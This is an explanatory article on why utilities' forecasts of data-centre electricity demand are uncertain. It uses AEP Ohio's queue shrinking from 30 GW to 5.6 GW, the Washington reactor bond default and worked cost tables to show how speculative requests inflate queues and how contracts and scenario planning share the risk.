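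The chances that requested load will arrive are hard to estimate, partly because developers approach several utilities at once before they choose a site, as *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) points out. If a developer wants one 1,000 MW campus and applies to four utilities, their queues grow by 4,000 MW, but at most one of the utilities will serve the campus. None of them can tell from its own queue whether it will be the one. Other applicants run out of money, withdraw when costs rise, or end up using less power than they planned. Some are speculators who have no customer yet and want a place in the queue in case one appears.

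American Electric Power (AEP), whose utilities serve parts of Ohio, Indiana and other states, generally counts a project in its forecast only if the customer has signed an agreement. In AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), new projects add 11.2 GW to peak demand by 2030. Contracts with minimum payments back 77% of the projects up to that date, and narrower letters of agreement back the rest. The forecast eventually rises to 26.1 GW, but it is much less certain after 2030 because most of the later increase comes from Ohio applicants who had only paid for a study.

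### Two errors that multiply

A forecaster who expects training compute to keep growing 4.2x a year may predict more data centres than companies will want in total. A utility that trusts its queue of connection requests may instead plan for data centres that companies want but will build somewhere else. Even if a forecast based on the compute trend were exactly right for the country, most utilities could still overestimate their own load.

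When both errors occur, their effects multiply. Suppose a utility has 4,000 MW of requests in its queue, expects half of that capacity to open, and assumes that sites will use 80% of the power they requested. It forecasts 1,600 MW. Half of the projects it counted on turn out to be duplicates that open elsewhere, which leaves 800 MW. Demand for AI then weakens, and developers cancel half of the remaining projects. The actual load is 400 MW, a quarter of the forecast, whereas either error alone would have left 800 MW.

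Utilities' errors in forecasting load also tend to occur together. Developers who expect rapid growth in AI apply for more sites and to more utilities, and the long queues then look like evidence of rapid growth. If expectations fall, developers withdraw from many queues at about the same time, and dropout rates that utilities estimated during the boom will be too low. Chip supply is a better check on a compute forecast than queues are, because a developer can apply four times for one campus but needs only one set of chips to fill it.

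### The Washington reactors

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, planners in the Pacific Northwest assumed that electricity demand would keep growing by 7% a year, as it had for twenty years. At that rate demand doubles about every ten years, and they expected serious shortages by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, began building five nuclear reactors, financed partly by municipal bonds.

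The energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend. At 7% a year, demand grows by 97% over ten years, but at 2% it grows by only 22%, so a region that slowed to 2% would need less than a quarter of the new supply it had planned. The agency finished one reactor. In July 1983, it announced that it couldn't pay $2.25 billion of its bonds, the largest public bond failure in US history. The bonds lost nearly 90% of their value, and the agency took another decade to reach final settlements. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that some customers in the region still pay for reactors that never produced electricity.

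Koomey and colleagues compared forecasts with actual generation between 2009 and 2023 for 14 utilities and grid operators, which together produced about three-quarters of US electricity. The forecasts were again typically too high, even before the AI boom.

### Earlier forecasts for computing

Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. Koomey and Masanet report in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that it then grew more slowly until 2010 and barely grew from 2010 to 2018. People used far more computing, but the industry offset most of the increase with more efficient equipment and cooling. If electricity use had kept doubling every five years, it would have reached about six times its 2005 level by 2018.

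Other forecasts were much further off. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) criticises an old worst-case estimate that data centres would use 7,933 TWh in 2030, or 24% of the world's electricity. Many such estimates multiplied expected internet traffic by the energy used per unit of traffic, with an allowance for efficiency. These quantities are all hard to predict, and errors in their growth rates compound. Gartner's forecast for 2026 is 565 TWh, about a fourteenth of that worst-case estimate. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) expects 2,354 TWh in 2035.

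Forecasts have also been too low. In early 2024, the IEA expected AI data centres to use 90 TWh in 2026, but AI-focused data centres already used 155 TWh in 2025. Patel and colleagues, who counted chips and buildings, came much closer. They predicted about 40 GW of IT power for AI by 2026, or 48 to 56 GW with cooling. The actual total is probably around 50 GW.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

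Forecasters of AI power demand are also extending an exponential trend, but theirs covers fewer years and is much steeper. At EPRI's middle growth rate, the power used by the largest training run doubles about every nine months, compared with every ten years for demand in the Pacific Northwest. If that growth stops, a forecaster who takes two years to notice will overestimate the power needed by a factor of more than six.

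Efficiency gains are less likely to make the forecast wrong than they were in the 2000s, because EPRI already assumes gains of 33 to 52% a year, close to the historical rates. Computing efficiency grew 54% a year until 2000, doubling every 1.6 years, and 31% a year after that, doubling every 2.6 years.

Some of the earlier efficiency savings can't be repeated. According to Patel and colleagues, the average ratio of a data centre's total power to the power used by its computing equipment fell from 2.20 in 2010 to about 1.55 in 2022, which cut the power needed for the same equipment by 30%. An AI site with a ratio of 1.3 could save at most another 23%, and only if it used no power for cooling or anything else besides computing. Even so, Koomey and Masanet think it is not yet clear how far efficiency will offset the growth in demand for AI.

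Unlike the future households in the Washington forecast, which covered a whole region's homes and businesses, a data-centre company can sign a contract for power it might use in ten years. Much of the new load also already exists. If a data centre closes, a finished power line can serve other customers, whereas the four unfinished reactors were useless. However, a single company can now remove a gigawatt from a utility's forecast by changing its plans.

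### How 30 GW became 5.6 GW in Ohio

AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio because its lines couldn't bring in any more power. Fifty customers had expressed interest in a total of 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg note in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* that this would have more than tripled AEP Ohio's own peak. By September 2025, the utility's parent company, AEP, put the queue at 38 GW.

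In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered AEP Ohio to introduce separate terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025). Applicants in the queue had 45 days to request a study of their site and pay for it. The fee was $10,000 to $100,000, according to the law firm Vorys. By the deadline, AEP Ohio had received requests for 36 sites with a total load of 13,022.7 MW, according to its letter to customers (AEP Ohio, 2025). Developers had earlier expressed interest in 30 GW, but they were willing to pay for studies of only 13 GW.

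The fee is trivial for a company planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on a campus, so many applicants who didn't pay it probably had no firm plans. But they also knew they would later have to sign long contracts with minimum payments. Some may have taken real projects to a utility with easier terms, in which case national demand fell by less than AEP Ohio's queue did.

The study modelled what would happen if any single line or transformer failed, and if a second one then failed. AEP Ohio concluded that it couldn't reliably serve any of the 13 GW until it had a major new transmission line or something comparable, expected around the end of 2031. About 4.4 GW of the load in central Ohio would need a further upgrade, with a provisional date of 2033. Customers then had 60 days to sign contracts or lose their places.

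They signed for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

| Stage | What the figure counts | Total | Share of first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new terms | Interest from 50 customers | 30 GW | 100% |
| September 2025 | Sites whose developers requested a paid study | 13.0 GW | 43% |
| February 2026 | Sites with signed contracts | 5.6 GW | 19% |

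AEP made its September 2025 forecast before customers had signed contracts. It multiplied the 13.0 GW by 85%, the minimum share that customers would have to pay for, and added the resulting 11.1 GW to its forecast for the 2030s. The same calculation with the signed contracts gives 4.8 GW.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association accused AEP Ohio of overstating demand by at least 3.3 GW even after the cut to 13 GW, according to Energy Central. The association objected to AEP Ohio using the 85% rule as grounds for treating speculative requests as guaranteed load. That objection is reasonable, since the rule determines what a customer pays and is weak evidence of how much power the customer will use.

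BloombergNEF cites AEP Ohio as evidence that financial commitments filter out weak applications. It found little evidence that requiring applicants to have more mature plans speeds up connections, and it considers most of the new policies too recent to judge. The Ohio evidence concerns only the length of the queue. It won't be clear until the 2030s whether the customers who signed will use the power.

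### The 191 GW at political risk

In November 2026, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned US data centre capacity faced new risk after the midterm elections. Wilden (2026) reports in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that the affected capacity is concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The estimate covers plans that new policies could affect, and is not a prediction that developers will cancel 191 GW.

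*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) shows how a similar count can produce such a figure. It uses a database of projects to add up the planned capacity in nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. The total is 158.6 GW, or 41% of all planned US capacity. Another 69.2 GW is in states where the winner of the governor's race wants to change tax breaks or other rules. Orennia's estimate falls between 158.6 GW and the combined total of about 228 GW.

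Projects that would never have opened also inflate such counts. Thomas's figures imply about 390 GW of planned capacity in the United States, more than the 327 GW that RAND forecast for all the world's AI data centres in 2030. Some of the projects are for later years or other kinds of computing, but many probably have no realistic prospect of getting chips. If developers would have gone ahead with only 19% of the 191 GW, as in Ohio, the elections put about 36 GW of real load at risk. Developers could move some of that load to other states or build it after a pause ends.

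A pause would have little effect on sites already being built. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimates that roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the top 20 states in 2027 is under construction. It projects another 62.2 GW nationally in 2028, but developers haven't started building most of it.

Other analysts expect far less. According to Egan, the consultancy Grid Strategies thinks data centre growth is unlikely to require much more than 65 GW through 2030. Barkin and colleagues expect nearly that much in 2028 alone. Because analysts disagree this much, a utility can't settle how much load to plan for by replacing its queue with an analyst's forecast.

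Texas, which has 88.4 GW of the capacity in Thomas's count, is auditing its queue. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centres until the audit is complete, according to McGuireWoods (2026). Capstone's *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message* notes that the state's grid operator, ERCOT, is due to report in mid-December. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, says developers' speculation has inflated queues across the country, especially in Texas.

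### Building too much or too little

If a utility builds too many lines and power plants, they bring in too little money and its customers may pay for them for decades, but if it builds too few, it risks blackouts. In August 2020, a heatwave pushed California's demand above the level planners had prepared for. This and other problems led grid operators to order power cuts on two days, and nearly half a million people lost power.

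A utility can often avoid blackouts by making a new data centre wait to connect. The delay costs the data-centre company perhaps $12 billion a year in lost chip rental for a 1 GW site, but it doesn't reduce anyone else's supply. Other customers risk blackouts mainly if the utility connects the site before securing enough power. If the utility builds too much, however, those customers pay for the unused capacity unless a contract protects them.

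A developer that can reserve power cheaply has a reason to ask for more than it needs. The utility may have little reason to object, because regulators usually let utilities earn a return on what they build. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists the utility profit model among the obstacles to curbing speculation.

Because grid equipment takes longer to build than a data centre, the utility also can't wait until construction starts on the site. Utilities use several tools to limit the risk of starting early:

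- Deposits and study fees make it more expensive to hold places in several queues.
- A take-or-pay contract makes the customer pay for a minimum share of its reserved power, whether or not it uses it. AEP sets the minimum at 85% for large new data centres in Ohio and charges an exit fee if a customer cancels. Virginia has a similar rule for transmission costs while a large site builds up its load, according to the Belfer Center.
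- Staged connection lets the utility add capacity in steps. AEP Ohio allows customers up to four years to reach full load. If some of those at the front of the queue don't sign, later applicants may be able to take their capacity.

### Who pays for a half-used gigawatt

Suppose a company reserves 1,000 MW and the utility builds lines and substations to serve it, at a cost of $240 million a year. To recover the cost, the utility charges $240,000 a year per megawatt. The site opens but never needs more than 500 MW.

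Without a minimum payment, the company pays 500 MW × $240,000, or $120 million a year, and other customers cover the remaining $120 million. If they buy 10 TWh a year, that adds 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $12 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. With an 85% minimum, the company pays for 850 MW, or $204 million, and the household pays an extra $3.60 a month.

| Outcome | Company pays per year | Others pay per year | Extra household cost per month |
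|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 1,000 MW | $240 million | nothing | nothing |
| Uses 500 MW, no minimum | $120 million | $120 million | $12.00 |
| Uses 500 MW, 85% minimum | $204 million | $36 million | $3.60 |
| Never opens, no minimum | nothing | $240 million | $24.00 |
| Never opens, 85% minimum | $204 million | $36 million | $3.60 |

The protection lasts only as long as the contract. If the contract runs for 12 years and the utility spreads the cost of the lines over 40, other customers could have to pay the full $240 million a year for the remaining 28 years. An exit fee worth three years of minimum payments would come to $612 million, which would cover the cost of the lines for about two and a half years.

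The company also has to be able to pay. If demand for AI fell sharply, many data-centre owners would need less power and have less money at the same time, so utilities would have the most trouble enforcing the contracts just when they needed the payments. AEP Ohio reduces this risk by requiring customers to provide collateral within 30 days of signing, unless they are exempt.

A contract for power lines may not protect customers from higher generation costs. AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants, so it didn't study whether the region would have enough generation for the new sites. PJM's auctions for that supply factor in forecast demand, so an inflated forecast can raise customers' bills before a data centre opens. The data centre's later payments for its lines won't refund those customers. An analysis quoted by Energy Central attributes conditions in the auction market almost entirely to data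 centres, including ones that have been forecast but not built.

### Planning for several futures

Koomey and Masanet recommend planning for a range of possible futures instead of a single forecast, as does the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A utility can then look for a "least regrets" plan, one that works reasonably well in most of those futures and isn't disastrous in the others.

Suppose data centres could add nothing, 1,000 MW or 2,000 MW to a utility's load. Each 1,000 MW of new grid capacity costs $240 million a year, and each 1,000 MW of demand that the utility can't serve costs the region $400 million a year in lost business. The next table shows the regret for each choice of capacity at each level of added load, meaning how much more that choice costs per year than the best choice for that load.

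| Choice | No new load | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | none | $160 million | $320 million |
| Build 1,000 MW | $240 million | none | $160 million |
| Build 2,000 MW | $480 million | $240 million | none |
| Build 1,000 MW with room to expand | $264 million | $24 million | $24 million |

The last option costs an extra $24 million a year for land and larger towers, which let the utility add another 1,000 MW if customers sign up for it. Its maximum regret is slightly higher than that of building only 1,000 MW, but it does much better if the load reaches 2,000 MW. An 85% minimum-payment contract for the first 1,000 MW would cut other customers' worst-case loss from $264 million to $60 million.

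The choice depends on the $400 million cost of unserved demand. If unserved demand cost the region less than $240 million per 1,000 MW, building nothing would be best in all three cases. Most of the cost of waiting falls on the data-centre company, so it makes sense to require the company to commit money before the utility builds. For example, PJM won't invite proposals for AEP Ohio's second regional upgrade until customers have signed contracts and AEP Ohio has submitted their load.

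Compute forecasts can help a utility choose its scenarios. In one, training runs keep growing at a single campus, and the developer asks for a second gigawatt within a few years. In another, developers spread their runs over several campuses, and the site stays at its original size. In a third, the largest runs stop growing, and the site switches to running models for customers. Lines and substations for the first gigawatt are useful in all three scenarios, but those for a second are needed only if training keeps growing at the one campus. A fourth scenario, in which the company leaves, determines how much collateral the utility should ask for before it builds anything.
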